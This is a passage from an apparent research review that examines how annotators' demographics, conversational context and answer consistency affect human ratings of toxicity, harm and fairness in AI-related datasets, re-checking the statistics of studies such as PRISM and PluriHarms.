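Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked about something closer to fairness in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate replies that a language model without safety training gave to prompts about gender. One of the five questions was about stereotypical gender bias, which the researchers defined as beliefs about a person's abilities and interests based on gender. For some replies, they told the model to answer as a believer in patriarchy, a Republican voter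 or an empathetic person, so the annotators saw a range of views.

Each annotator rated five replies on each question, using a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The analysis again included a separate baseline for each annotator to account for several answers coming from the same person.

Men rated the replies as less stereotyped than women did. The odds ratio was 0.791, which means the odds were 20.9% lower for men, though Ali and colleagues write that the men's ratings were 20.9% lower. If 50% of women agreed that a reply was stereotyped, about 44% of men would agree. The result that men found the replies "18% less toxic" is also a change in odds, based on an odds ratio of 0.821.

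Politics, ethnicity, age and country had no significant effect on answers to the stereotype question. The odds ratio was 1.04 for conservatives relative to liberals (p = 0.67) and almost exactly 1 for Black relative to White annotators (p = 0.98). The Black–White estimate is imprecise because only 138 annotators were Black. Based on its p-value, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.2. A racial difference about as large as the one between men and women is therefore just possible, but a much larger one is unlikely.

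The two studies covered different stereotypes, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the image study, where ethnicity mattered most for biased content. The 450 biased images touched on ethnicity, nationality, religion and class as well as gender, while Ali and colleagues asked only about gender stereotypes. Perhaps people notice bias more readily when it concerns a group they belong to. Neither study tested this explanation directly, and a test would need the same annotators to judge comparable stereotypes about several groups.

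Politics and race showed no effect on the stereotype ratings, but they were related to how the same people rated the same replies for emotional awareness. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and Black annotators had 44% higher odds than White annotators. (The abstract gives 27.9% for conservatives, but that figure is for a different question, about sensitivity.) A developer who looked only at the emotional awareness ratings would have concluded that race and politics matter and gender does not, while one who looked only at the stereotype ratings would have concluded the opposite.

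### Agreement within a group and with outsiders

Average scores can hide how united a group is. Women might score images higher than men because nearly all women are slightly stricter, or because a minority of them are much stricter. Prabhakaran and colleagues developed a measure for this, the group association index. It starts from Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of inter-annotator agreement:

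alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 at chance level. The index divides agreement inside a group by agreement between the group and everyone else, with the second figure calculated in a similar way:

group association index = agreement within the group ÷ agreement with outsiders

In the image study, Black Gen Z annotators had an agreement score of 0.3259 with each other and 0.2353 with everyone else. Dividing the first score by the second gives their index, about 1.385, which is the highest of any group in the study. An index of 1 would mean that they agreed equally with each other and with outsiders. An index below 1 means that a group's members agree more with outsiders than with each other, which suggests that the category combines people with quite different views.

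To test whether an index could be due to chance, Prabhakaran and colleagues shuffled the demographic profiles among the annotators many times and recalculated the index each time. If random groups often produce an equally extreme value, chance could explain the real group's value. Each annotator's answers stay together in the shuffle, so the test doesn't count one person's many answers as independent evidence.

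Two studies have now calculated the index for the same combinations of race and gender, and the results mostly disagree.

| Annotators | Safety of chatbot replies (Prabhakaran and colleagues) | Harmfulness of images (Rastogi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 1.13* | 1.12* |
| Black men | 0.83 | 1.07 |
| Latine women | 1.20* | 1.03 |
| Latine men | 1.07 | 0.99 |
| White women | 0.75* | 1.14* |
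| White men | 1.26** | 1.02 |

*Group association index. One asterisk marks p < 0.05, and two mark results that remain significant after a correction for testing many groups.*

White men stood out most in the chatbot data, where they chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one, but they did not stand out in the image data. White women agreed with each other unusually little in the chatbot study and somewhat more than average in the image study. Asian women had an index of 0.54 in the chatbot study, but the image study separated East Asian from South Asian women, and both groups had an index above 1. Only Black women had a significant index above 1 in both studies, and neither result remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

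The studies differ in material, countries and other respects, so the second does not refute the first. But the chatbot figures come from very few people, such as nine White men and nine Asian women, whereas the image study had about 64 people in each combination of race and gender. I am reluctant to treat any of the 2023 values for particular groups as stable facts about those groups.

The image study also gives a reason to consider age when recruiting annotators. Prabhakaran and colleagues found no significant index for any generation and suggested that recruiting by age might matter less than recruiting by race and gender. Rastogi and colleagues also found little for generations as a whole, but the index was 1.29 for Black millennials and 1.385 for Black Gen Z annotators, compared with 1.06 for Black annotators aged 44 or over. The first two values remained significant after correction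 for multiple tests. A team that recruited Black annotators without regard to age could miss this pattern.

The index does not show whether a group is stricter or more lenient than others, and because it is a ratio, it can be large even when both numbers are small. Prabhakaran and colleagues also applied it to social media comments that 4,309 people in 21 countries had judged for offensiveness. The highest value, 2.225, was for people over 50 in China and culturally related countries. Their agreement was 0.137 with each other and 0.061 with everyone else, so even within this group, people agreed only slightly more than they would by chance.

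### Weak predictions and shifted averages

A serious objection to this line of research is that agreement within groups is low, so an annotator's demographics poorly predict how that person will judge a particular item. In Ali and colleagues' study, alpha for toxicity was 0.38 among both women and men, 0.35 among White annotators, 0.44 among Black annotators, 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. They do not report these figures for stereotypes. In the image study, agreement was 0.24 among all annotators and about 0.33 in the most cohesive group. Young Black annotators agreed with each other more than random annotators did, but they still disagreed a great deal.

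The odds ratio for stereotypes suggests that gender predicts little about an annotator's answer. A ratio of about 0.79 would result if 53% of women and 47% of men agreed that a reply was stereotyped. Guessing "stereotyped" for every woman and "not stereotyped" for every man would then be right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With equal numbers of women and men, gender would account for about 0.4% of the variation in answers.

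Homan and colleagues' figures for safety do not isolate the effect of demographics. A model with only annotators and conversations as predictors explained 58.8% of the variation, and one that added demographics and the phase of data collection explained 60.4%. Demographics could matter a lot and still barely raise the total, because the first model already gives each annotator a personal level of strictness, including any part that comes from race, gender or age. Without the baselines for annotators and conversations, the second model's other predictors explained 28.1%, but that includes the phase, which produced the largest differences.

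Rastogi and colleagues asked a small language model to score the images, with or without telling it which demographic group's perspective to take. The correlation with that group's real scores rose from 0.024 without this information to about 0.23 with it, which is still low. The demographic information may not account for the whole increase, because the prompt that included it also explained which end of the scale meant "safe", while the shorter prompt did not.

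Still, a characteristic that barely helps to predict one person's answer can change the majority label from a large panel. In the example where 53% of women and 47% of men call the reply stereotyped, a majority of five randomly chosen women would call it stereotyped about 56% of the time, compared with about 44% for five men. With panels of 1,001, the figures would be about 97% for women and about 3% for men. Individual differences cancel out as a panel grows, but the difference between group averages remains, so hiring more annotators from the same group makes the label more consistent without making it more representative.

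This example is deliberately close to the dividing line. If 80% of women called a reply stereotyped, the same odds ratio would put men at about 76%, and both groups would produce the same majority label. A small average difference therefore matters mostly for contested items, or when a developer keeps the scores instead of a yes-or-no verdict.

Averages over many items can hide large gaps on a few. Race alone had no clear effect across the 1,340 conversations, yet Black and White annotators were 34 percentage points apart on the lynching-tree exchange. One example picked from so many conversations is weak evidence, since some large gaps will arise by chance. But earlier research by Sap and colleagues, as described by Homan and colleagues, also suggests that the effect of demographics depends on the content. Annotators' demographics were more strongly related to whether they found anti-Black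 posts offensive than to their judgments of vulgar posts or posts in African American English.

Demographic categories are also crude stand-ins for social position. Aroyo and colleagues explicitly use them as proxies for experiences that are hard to measure, and people in every category of their data can share some of these experiences. Homan and colleagues cite a survey by Kumar and colleagues in which 17,280 people judged social media posts. People who often saw others targeted by toxic content were less likely to call a post toxic. Two women of the same age and race could differ in how often they see this, and their disagreement would look random in a dataset that recorded only their demographics.

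## How the same annotator judges differently from one scenario to the next

The same person may judge the same words differently when the earlier conversation, the speaker or the people affected change. Comparisons between groups of annotators don't capture this, because they give each person one fixed social position. Researchers test for it by keeping a text fixed and changing its context. Many show the two versions to different people, which reveals how context changes the typical judgment but not whether any one annotator would have changed their answer. A few studies had the same people judge both versions. One of these asked about fairness, and most of the others measured toxicity, abuse, harm or safety.

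### The earlier conversation

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, tested whether context changed how annotators judged 250 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss their work. One group saw each comment on its own, and a separate group also saw the discussion's title and the previous comment. Three people in each group decided whether a comment was toxic, meaning rude or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of the discussion. The label changed for 13 comments (5.2%): nine became toxic and four stopped being toxic. For example, "Great argument!" looks like praise unless the reader knows it replies to a comment calling someone "inherently stupid".

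Some of the 13 labels might have changed anyway, because another three people can reach a different majority from the same information. A second group judging the comments without context would have shown how often this happens.

In a larger study, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) showed five annotators 10,000 online comments, each with the comment it answered. They compared the results with older judgments by ten people who had seen no context. The yes-or-no label changed for 5.3% of comments, almost the same share as in the smaller study. The toxicity score, which is the share of annotators who called a comment toxic, changed for 33.9%. It fell for 24.3% and rose for 9.6%.

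The 33.9% is a poor measure of the effect of context because the two panels differed in size. If one person in a panel of ten objects, the score is 10%, which a panel of five cannot produce. Suppose every annotator has a 3% chance of calling any comment toxic, with or without context. About 23% of comments would then score lower with the panel of five than with the panel of ten, and about 14% would score higher, even though context had no effect. Fewer comments scored above 20% when annotators saw the context. This is better evidence of an effect, because the panel that saw the context was smaller, and a smaller panel would by itself tend to produce more high scores.

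A few judgments also changed greatly with context. One comment accused somebody of "innate bigotry and racism", and 70% of annotators who saw it alone called it toxic. None did after reading the comment it answered, which complained that people who had destroyed the environment in their own country were now coming to do the same in the commenter's.

In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021) had workers label 8,018 tweets for abuse twice, about three months apart, once with the earlier messages visible and once without. They hired from the same pool both times to reduce the effect of differences between annotators. Workers labelled 10% of the tweets abusive when they could see the earlier messages and 18% when they could not. The net difference is 672 tweets, so at least 8.4% of the labels changed, and the true share is higher if some tweets changed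 in the opposite direction.

Swearing explains much of the difference. Annotators who saw only the tweet mostly treated profanity as abuse. The correlation between profanity and abuse labels was 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match, but it fell to 0.39 when annotators could read the conversation. In one exchange, a user joked about making an angry phone call, and another played along by swearing and pretending to hang up. Without the first message, the reply looks like part of a real quarrel.

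Menini and colleagues also report that when annotators could see the earlier messages in a conversation, they labelled 12% of tweets abusive after one earlier message and 6% after six or more. Part of this difference comes from the tweets themselves, because even without context, annotators labelled fewer tweets abusive in the longest conversations (14%) than in the shortest (20%). But seeing the context cut the number of abusive labels by 42% in the shortest conversations and by 56% in the longest, so the extra messages probably explain some of the difference too.

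Seeing the context made annotators judge the Wikipedia comments somewhat more harshly and the tweets more leniently. This may be because friends on Twitter swear at each other in fun, while people arguing on Wikipedia can insult each other in polite words. Because context shifted the two sets of judgments in opposite directions, a developer can't correct labels collected without it by making them all stricter or all more lenient.

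### The speaker and the people affected

Even when annotators see the earlier conversation, they may not know who is speaking. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, studied how much this matters for slurs. They started with 109 tweets in which non-binary people had used a slur for LGBTQ+ people without apparent hostility, and made more versions by inserting other slurs. Two annotators from a group of six, all transgender or non-binary, judged each version twice, once assuming that its author belonged to the group the slur refers to and once assuming that the author did not. The annotators called 15.5% of the texts harmful in the first case and 82.4% in the second.

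The same annotators gave these opposite answers about the same words partly because of their instructions. The definition of harm listed nine things that make a post harmful when an outsider does them, such as using a slur pejoratively or stereotyping a minority. Only two things made a post harmful whoever wrote it: causing reasonable fear of injury and defending an oppressive system. Even an annotator who only applied these rules would have been much stricter with outsiders. Dorn and colleagues then dropped 88 cases in which one annotator saw harm and the other saw none, which makes the annotators appear to agree more than they did.

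Under the rules, annotators still had to decide for themselves what counts as pejorative. They were more forgiving of outsiders who quoted a slur or discussed its meaning, and they agreed less often about outsiders (69.5% of cases) than about members of the group (83%). Six people can't represent a whole community. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues that dividing annotators into insiders and outsiders also hides differences among the insiders.

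The study most directly about fairness judgments varied the race of the people affected. In *Balancing Act*, Alkhathlan, Cachel and colleagues (2024) asked 480 people in the United States to rate how fairly a committee had distributed scholarships, from 1 ("not fair at all") to 6 ("completely fair"). Participants saw eight students' grades and a ranking that gave $8,000 to the first student, $7,000 to the second and so on down to $1,000. The students were Black or White for half of the participants and belonged to made-up "purple" and "yellow" groups for the other half. Each participant rated some rankings in which one group had the higher grades and some in which the other did.

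People mostly preferred rankings that followed the grades, but the students' race affected how strongly they did so. In one version, six students of one race had higher grades than two students of the other, and the awards followed the grades. When the six were Black, 92% of participants gave a rating of 4 or more, compared with 70% when the six were White. In another version, the two students with the best grades lost places so that neither group came out ahead overall. When the two were Black, 5% rated this as fair, compared with 18% when they were White.

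The two results are easier to understand together: participants were happier to see Black students receive what their grades had earned, and less willing to see them lose it. Alkhathlan and colleagues present the results as biases in opposite directions, the first towards Black students and the second towards White ones.

Forty people rated each version, so the two gaps amount to about nine people and five people. No other ranking differed significantly by race, and with 42 such comparisons, a couple of large gaps could appear by chance. The comparison with made-up groups provides stronger evidence. Ratings depended significantly in some way on which group had the higher grades in five of the six Black–White conditions but in none of the six purple–yellow conditions, although the grades and awards followed the same design.

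A participant could rate the two cases differently and still be consistent. Some participants gave social and economic disadvantage as a reason to adjust a ranking. Someone who believes that Black students usually face more obstacles would not consider the two cases alike.

### Chatbot replies and the people who use them

People who compare chatbot replies often know little about the user who asked the question. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) had people compare two chatbots' replies to questions such as "Is coffee good for you?" Some evaluators saw only the question, while others also saw invented details about the user, such as whether that person had high blood pressure. Both groups judged the same replies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat Llama 3.1 405B on 58.75% of questions without the details and on 45.88% with them, while ties rose from 3.75% to 17.65%.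 These figures measure overall preference, not fairness, and the evaluators who saw the details were different people from those who didn't.

The effect was smaller for the other two pairs of chatbots, whose win rates moved by at most about four percentage points. With the replies held fixed, the human evaluators kept the same favourite in all three pairs, although the paper's abstract reports that context can flip the ranking of two models. AI models acting as judges changed their favourite in all three pairs.

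AI judges may therefore react to context more strongly than people do, which matters because newer studies rely on them. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had another AI model score its safety from 1 to 7. The average was about 5 when the judge knew nothing about the user. It dropped to about 3 when the judge saw the profile of a highly vulnerable user, and rose slightly for users with few vulnerabilities. One example in the paper is a plan for losing weight before a big event, which might suit a healthy 27-year-old runner but could endanger a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) made a similar comparison with real conversations, some of which fell from the top safety score to the bottom once the AI judge saw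 the user's profile.

*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) paired each of 450 harmful-looking requests with one safe and one unsafe context. About 21 human annotators judged each of the resulting 900 items, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page. Context had a statistically significant effect on their judgments (p < 0.0001). This is unsurprising, because the researchers designed the contexts to be safe or unsafe. The p-value also doesn't measure how many judgments changed.

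None of these chatbot studies examined whether a reply was fair, but who the user is probably affects judgments of fairness too. An annotator might find advice to hide a career break practical if they think a job applicant asked for it, and unfair if they think it came from an employer's hiring guide.

### Asking annotators which identities mattered

The experiments show that context changes judgments, but they show little about annotators' reasons. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, asked annotators directly. In their method, reflexive annotating, annotators judge a text while also considering and writing down how their own social position shaped the judgment. Thirty people recruited through Prolific took part, and five later gave interviews of about an hour. Of the 30, 14 were men, 13 were women and three were non-binary; 17 were White and ten were Black.

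Annotators first listed their ethnicity, gender and ability (including disability), then noted how each had helped or harmed them in areas such as education and work. They then rated the fairness of two short texts, a job advertisement for a secretary and an advertisement for beauty products, in random order. They could click an icon to read a definition of fairness, which combined freedom from bias with equal opportunities and attention to "diverse needs". The definition did not cover what to do when these aims conflict.

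Next, the annotators reread each text, highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, linked each passage to one or more identities and explained the connection. They could choose from 11 identities, including class, religion and native language, and add their own. One non-binary annotator, who objected to the pressure that the vacancy put on women, added feminist activism and sex assigned at birth.

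P2, a Black woman, drew on different parts of her social position when judging the two texts. The vacancy's reference to a male-dominated executive team struck her as slightly misogynistic, and she connected that rating with her gender. She connected her rating of the advertisement with her ethnicity, because she saw in it an assumption that non-white skin is inferior. An ordinary dataset would list her as Black and female beside both ratings, without showing which part of her identity she had connected with each.

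Two other women read one line of the advertisement in opposite ways. It promised "the flawless fairness you truly deserve", where "fairness" presumably means a light complexion. P3, who is Black, wrote that this made her feel good because she was unhappy with how her skin looked and felt. P17, who is White, took it to mean that she was not pretty enough for society. Demographic fields would not have predicted P3's reaction, since P2, who is also a Black woman, found the advertisement demeaning to people with darker skin. But P3's comment describes a feeling, and she may still have thought the advertisement unfair. Arzberger and colleagues note that personal reactions like hers could distract annotators from the question about fairness.

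P21, also a Black woman, first called the vacancy "very fair". While explaining her judgment, she noticed that it asked for native English speakers, which could exclude bilingual people who speak English perfectly. A developer who kept only her first rating would have missed this objection.

These cases suggest that demographic fields don't show which part of a person's position matters for a particular judgment. In a statistical model with one effect for gender, being a woman shifts every rating by the same amount. But P2's answers suggest that the effect of gender may be large for one text and close to zero for another. The study by Ali and colleagues also suggested this, since gender and race mattered for different questions.

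*STAR* (2024) compared annotators' judgments of chatbot conversations on a larger scale. Annotators who belonged to the group being discussed judged that the chatbot had broken rules against hate speech or stereotyping in 45% of cases, compared with 30% for other annotators. A Muslim man would be an insider for a conversation about Muslims but an outsider for one about women, so his religion might matter in the first and his gender in the second. However, when the researchers analysed the two rules separately, the difference was significant only for hate speech, so the result is weaker evidence about stereotyping, which is closer to fairness.

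### Whether identity caused the ratings

Arzberger and colleagues' study can't establish that gender or ethnicity caused anyone's rating. Every annotator answered the preparatory questions before rating the texts, so there is no comparison group. Arzberger and colleagues write that one purpose of these questions was to "prime workers to link identity to value judgments". Annotators who then had to link an identity to a passage may have found a connection that played no part in their original reaction.

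The annotators may also have been labelling what each text was about. The vacancy mentioned a male-dominated team, an obvious reason to choose gender, and the advertisement promised fair skin, an obvious reason to choose ethnicity. Many people would make the same choices whatever their own background. The researchers deliberately filled the texts with such cues, and two texts are too few to separate the effect of an annotator's position from the effect of the topic.

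Annotators also didn't need personal experience to reach a judgment. P25, a man of White and Black Caribbean background, said in his interview that he didn't think he had ever faced discrimination in hiring, but he could imagine how he would feel if an employer accepted only women. If his rating came from sympathy, his own identities would explain little of it.

P21's second thoughts may also have a simpler explanation. The task made her reread the vacancy and look for unfair passages, so she might have noticed the language requirement without considering her identity. A comparison group that reread the texts and explained its ratings, but answered no questions about identity, would help distinguish the two explanations.

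The identities annotators attached are also unreliable as data. P21 wrote that people on lower incomes might feel excluded by luxury beauty products, but she attached only her gender. Arzberger and colleagues treat this as a mismatch. Her comment also mentioned the beauty standards women face, so her choice was incomplete, not wrong, but anyone counting identities without reading the explanations would miss her point about class. Other explanations were too short to interpret. P2 highlighted the word "exclusive" in the advertisement and noted only that the text used it. P10 said in her interview that she had not written down her approval of one passage because she thought it was obvious.

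A stronger test would combine this method with the design of the scholarship experiment. Researchers could randomly assign annotators to reflect or not, give them many texts, and change one detail at a time, such as the race of the person affected. If reflection changes ratings, the two groups' average ratings would differ. If the identities that annotators name guide their judgments, those who named ethnicity should react more to a change of race than those who named gender. Until someone runs such a test, the explanations are best treated as evidence of how people understand their own judgments.

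### The burden on annotators

Reflection takes time. The annotators spent an average of 32 minutes on the task, and the slowest took 67. At the study's rate of £9 an hour, each text cost about £2.40, so 10,000 judgments would cost around £24,000 and take nearly 2,700 hours. Longer assignments would be cheaper per text because annotators would prepare only once.

The work can also be painful. P25 became emotional when he remembered trying to fit in as a child. P16, a woman, felt guilty and awkward about admitting that being White had given her advantages. Annotators labelling a job advertisement would not normally be asked to disclose either kind of thing, and neither person could have known which memories the questions would bring back.

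Some annotators wrote very little. One man's comment was the single word "Women", and another participant wrote about people working hard to gain knowledge, with no clear connection to fairness. Arzberger and colleagues interpret such answers as strategic withdrawal, a choice not to put in more thought or emotion. This is plausible for paid work that rewards speed, but a one-word answer could equally come from confusion or carelessness. If the people with the most painful experiences are the most likely to withdraw, the method will also miss some of the explanations it is meant to collect.

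Privacy is harder to protect than in ordinary annotation. P22 felt uncomfortable sharing personal information until she was assured that Prolific would not pass it on, while P25 found it easier to be open because he was typing alone and anonymously. Removing names may not be enough, because age, ethnicity, disability and a remembered incident could together identify someone even if no single detail would.

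Arzberger and colleagues suggest shortening the preparation and keeping the full method for high-stakes or morally complicated cases. This would save time, but those cases are probably also the most likely to bring up painful memories.

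## Telling real differences of view from unreliable answers

In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, one annotator scored the same exchange three times. A user had written "Hello", the chatbot had answered "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and the annotator gave the reply 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues, who report the case, argue that developers should ask whether annotators have a view at all before deciding how to combine their views. Two annotators who disagree about whether a reply is fair may have different values, or one of them may have answered almost at random.

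### Four sources of disagreement

Some annotators have no opinion about an item and answer only because the task requires it. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. The political scientist Philip Converse described the problem in 1964, when he found that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. A developer can test for non-attitudes by repeating an item after enough others that the annotator won't remember the first answer. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) describes such checks as especially valuable for subjective tasks, where annotators need not agree with each other but each should give much the same answer both times.

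Other annotators form an opinion on the spot, from whatever stands out at the time, which is called a constructed preference. One PRISM annotator scored a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced once and evasive the other time. Researchers can test for constructed preferences by rewording the item without changing its meaning. Psychologists have found, for example, that people choose differently after reading about a 90% survival rate than after reading about a 10% mortality rate. The test also needs exact repeats of the item, because some answers will change even when the wording stays the same.

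Annotators can also read the same word differently. Someone who always takes "fair" to mean equal outcomes may pass both of these tests while answering a different question from someone who takes it to mean equal treatment. Researchers look for this by comparing how individual items behave across groups. In simplified form, the model resembles the one Homan and colleagues used for safety verdicts, with an extra term added:

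log-odds of answering "unfair" = the reply's severity + the annotator's strictness + an extra term for this reply and this group

*Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) used a related model for hate speech. If women are slightly stricter than men about every reply, the strictness term accounts for the gap and the extra terms are close to zero. If women and men agree about slurs but disagree about replies that give different career advice to each sex, the extra terms for those replies are large. *Rating the Raters* (2026) describes similar tests for AI models acting as annotators. Where the models disagreed most with people, their answers seemed to reflect a more literal reading of the severe questions in a hate speech questionnaire but a broader use of the overall label "hate speech".

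Evidence from human annotators suggests that groups do respond to somewhat different cues. Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026), in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, analysed 44,813 judgments of comments about people of colour. White annotators' hate speech scores depended more on explicit words for attack and violence, while the scores of annotators of colour depended more on material that needs context. These differences explained only 1.9% of the variation left after accounting for the cues both groups shared. The significance test did not account for annotators judging several comments each, and the distinctive words changed considerably with a different language model. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, built a questionnaire on how people arrive at a hate speech label, and the answers of 170 annotators varied with age and personality.

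Annotators can respond to different cues even when they read a word the same way. Two groups may agree on what "hateful" means but disagree about how much harm a particular remark does. That would be a settled difference of values, which researchers can't test for directly. They have to infer it from answers that stay the same when the question is repeated or reworded, given by people who understand the question in the same way. For instance, two annotators may share a definition of fairness and agree that a job advertisement excludes non-native speakers, but disagree about whether the employer has a good enough reason.

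### Inconsistent scores in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets, neither of which measures fairness, for near-identical items that the same person had scored. They counted a gap of 15 points or more between the two scores as an inconsistency. PRISM, which measures how much people like a reply, had 136 such gaps in 683 pairs (19.9%). *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100, had 240 in 673 pairs (35.7%).

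Many of the PRISM gaps were not contradictions. In 70 of the 136 pairs, the chatbot's two replies differed, so different scores may have been deserved. Another 21 pairs had the same reply from two different models, and one had slightly different prompts. That left 44 pairs where an annotator had scored the same reply from the same model to the same message twice.

The paper also gives a median inconsistency rate per annotator of 56.4% for PRISM, which differs from the 19.9% figure because the two come from different sets of pairs. An appendix reports gaps in 54.9% of 43,933 PRISM pairs, which fits the median. The 683 pairs could hardly have produced that median, because they amount to less than one pair for every two of the 1,396 annotators in the larger analysis, and an annotator with a single pair can only have a rate of 0% or 100%.

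The larger set is also poor evidence that people contradict themselves. PRISM annotators often scored several models' replies to one message, and the appendix appears to match pairs by the message alone, so many pairs probably contain two different answers to the same question. In the appendix's data, gaps occurred in 54.8% of pairs with identical messages and, by subtraction, in 51.4% of pairs with only loosely similar messages (a similarity between 0.6 and 0.7, where 1 means identical). If the gaps came from people rating the same content inconsistently, they should be rarer when the content is more alike.

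The 44 exact repeats are better evidence. The two scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average gap of 35. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases by hand:

| Explanation | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 | A correct answer about whether one can bury a geocache | 89, 15 |
| Opinion formed on the spot | 14 | Cookbook advice for a user who wanted a short story about chicken and dumplings | 100, 50 |
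| Confusion or inattention | 4 | A chatbot that only repeated the user's question | 47, 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | A chatbot that agreed with a user's political statement | 63, 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues looked only at repeated ratings with a large gap between scores. They acknowledge that this gives no base rate, so the 25 cases do not mean that 57% of annotators' answers reflect no opinion. One person can also supply several cases, since three scores for "Hello" make three pairs.

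The sorting is open to question because Ghafouri and colleagues partly decided each case by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. They put all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, under "no real opinion", and none of the 18 that involved opinions, values or creative tasks. They consider this evidence that their categories are meaningful, but their method made this pattern likely. Only four of the 44 cases concerned values, the kind of content closest to fairness.

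The annotators may also have had reasons that the data don't record. Someone who scores several replies side by side may give a plain greeting 100 when the others are bad and 10 when they are charming. Four of the nine PRISM examples printed in the paper include a score of exactly 50, which might mean the annotator left the slider in the middle.

### Similar requests with different wording

The 673 PluriHarms pairs also overstate inconsistency. They come from only seven pairs of requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues thought four of the seven differed in substance. For example, one request asked how to win the trust of children under 12 online, and its partner asked the same about teenagers aged 14 to 16. By the definitions in the appendix, annotators gave the worse request a clearly higher score, as expected, in 106 of the 673 cases. The total of 240 gaps includes these 106 cases, even though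 the annotators had noticed a difference that the researchers considered real.

A closer analysis in the same paper found 78 inconsistent cases (11.6%). In 31 of them, the annotator rated the milder request as more harmful by over 15 points. In the other 47, the annotator's ratings differed by more than 30 points between requests that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent. These 47 made up 16.7% of the answers on those pairs. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

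We can't attribute these gaps to wording, because PluriHarms annotators rated each request only once, and nobody knows how many would have changed their score by 30 points on seeing the identical text again. However, the average scores for the two reactor requests differed by 15 points (80 and 65), which suggests that the wording shifted scores in a common direction. For two requests about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of annotators had gaps of more than 30 points, but the averages were almost equal (48 and 49), as we would expect if people were wavering in both directions.

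One researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and a reader could disagree. For example, a request about "ignoring alarms" sounds like sabotage, while one about maximising power output might sound like a misguided engineering question.

Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people, but the reported results are inconsistent. The average score moved by 17.7 points across two pairs, with a standard deviation of 11.5, which implies an average shift of about 26 points for one pair. Yet only about 13% of the participants, or two people, had a gap of 15 points or more. Even if those two had moved by the full 99 points and everyone else by 14, the average shift would have been only about 25 points.

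### Consistency and harm verdicts

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests in PluriHarms. According to the paper's appendix, they repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and called a request harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the more consistent half of annotators gave a different verdict on 17 requests, and panels from the less consistent half on 11.

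Seventeen of 150 is 11.3%. Adding the 11 gives 28, or 18.7%, so the published figure may combine two comparisons, only one of which involves removing inconsistent people. In their discussion section, Ghafouri and colleagues also write that the filter removed "only the most inconsistent annotators", but it removed half of all annotators. Removing a random half would probably have flipped some verdicts too, especially for requests with scores near 50, but they do not report that comparison.

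The measure of inconsistency used here does not involve repeated items at all. AI models sorted the requests into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and Ghafouri and colleagues calculated this ratio for each annotator and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's scores within the theme ÷ variance expected in a random set of the same annotator's scores

A low ratio means that the person gave similar scores to all the requests in a theme. But Li and colleagues deliberately wrote requests at many levels of harm, from benign to extreme. An annotator who distinguishes between asking about self-harm to prevent it and asking for a method will give varied scores, which is measured as inconsistency, while someone who gives 95 to anything that mentions self-harm will look very consistent.

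Annotators with low ratios gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than those with high ratios, and the correlation between ratio and average score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes harm judgments more permissive. Part of the link could come from the scale's upper limit, because a strict annotator's scores have little room to vary upward before reaching 100.

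Suppose a lenient annotator scores five serious requests 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and five milder ones 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. A strict annotator ranks all ten the same way but scores each 40 points higher, up to the limit of 100, so the serious requests get 90, 100, 100, 100 and 100. The inconsistency ratio for that theme is about 0.38 for the lenient annotator and 0.06 for the strict one, although neither has contradicted themselves.

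The size of this effect depends on the themes. Among the five milder requests, the strict annotator would have the higher ratio, about 0.74. Li and colleagues also chose mostly requests of intermediate harm, which leaves more room at the top of the scale. The ceiling may therefore be part of the explanation, but we can't tell from the published results how much it contributes. Ghafouri and colleagues could check this by recalculating the correlation without the annotators who often used 0 or 100.

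### Repeated judgments in other studies

Studies that repeat items by design give a clearer picture. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. This question is closer to fairness than a harm score is, because it concerns who deserves priority. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Six scenarios appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats.

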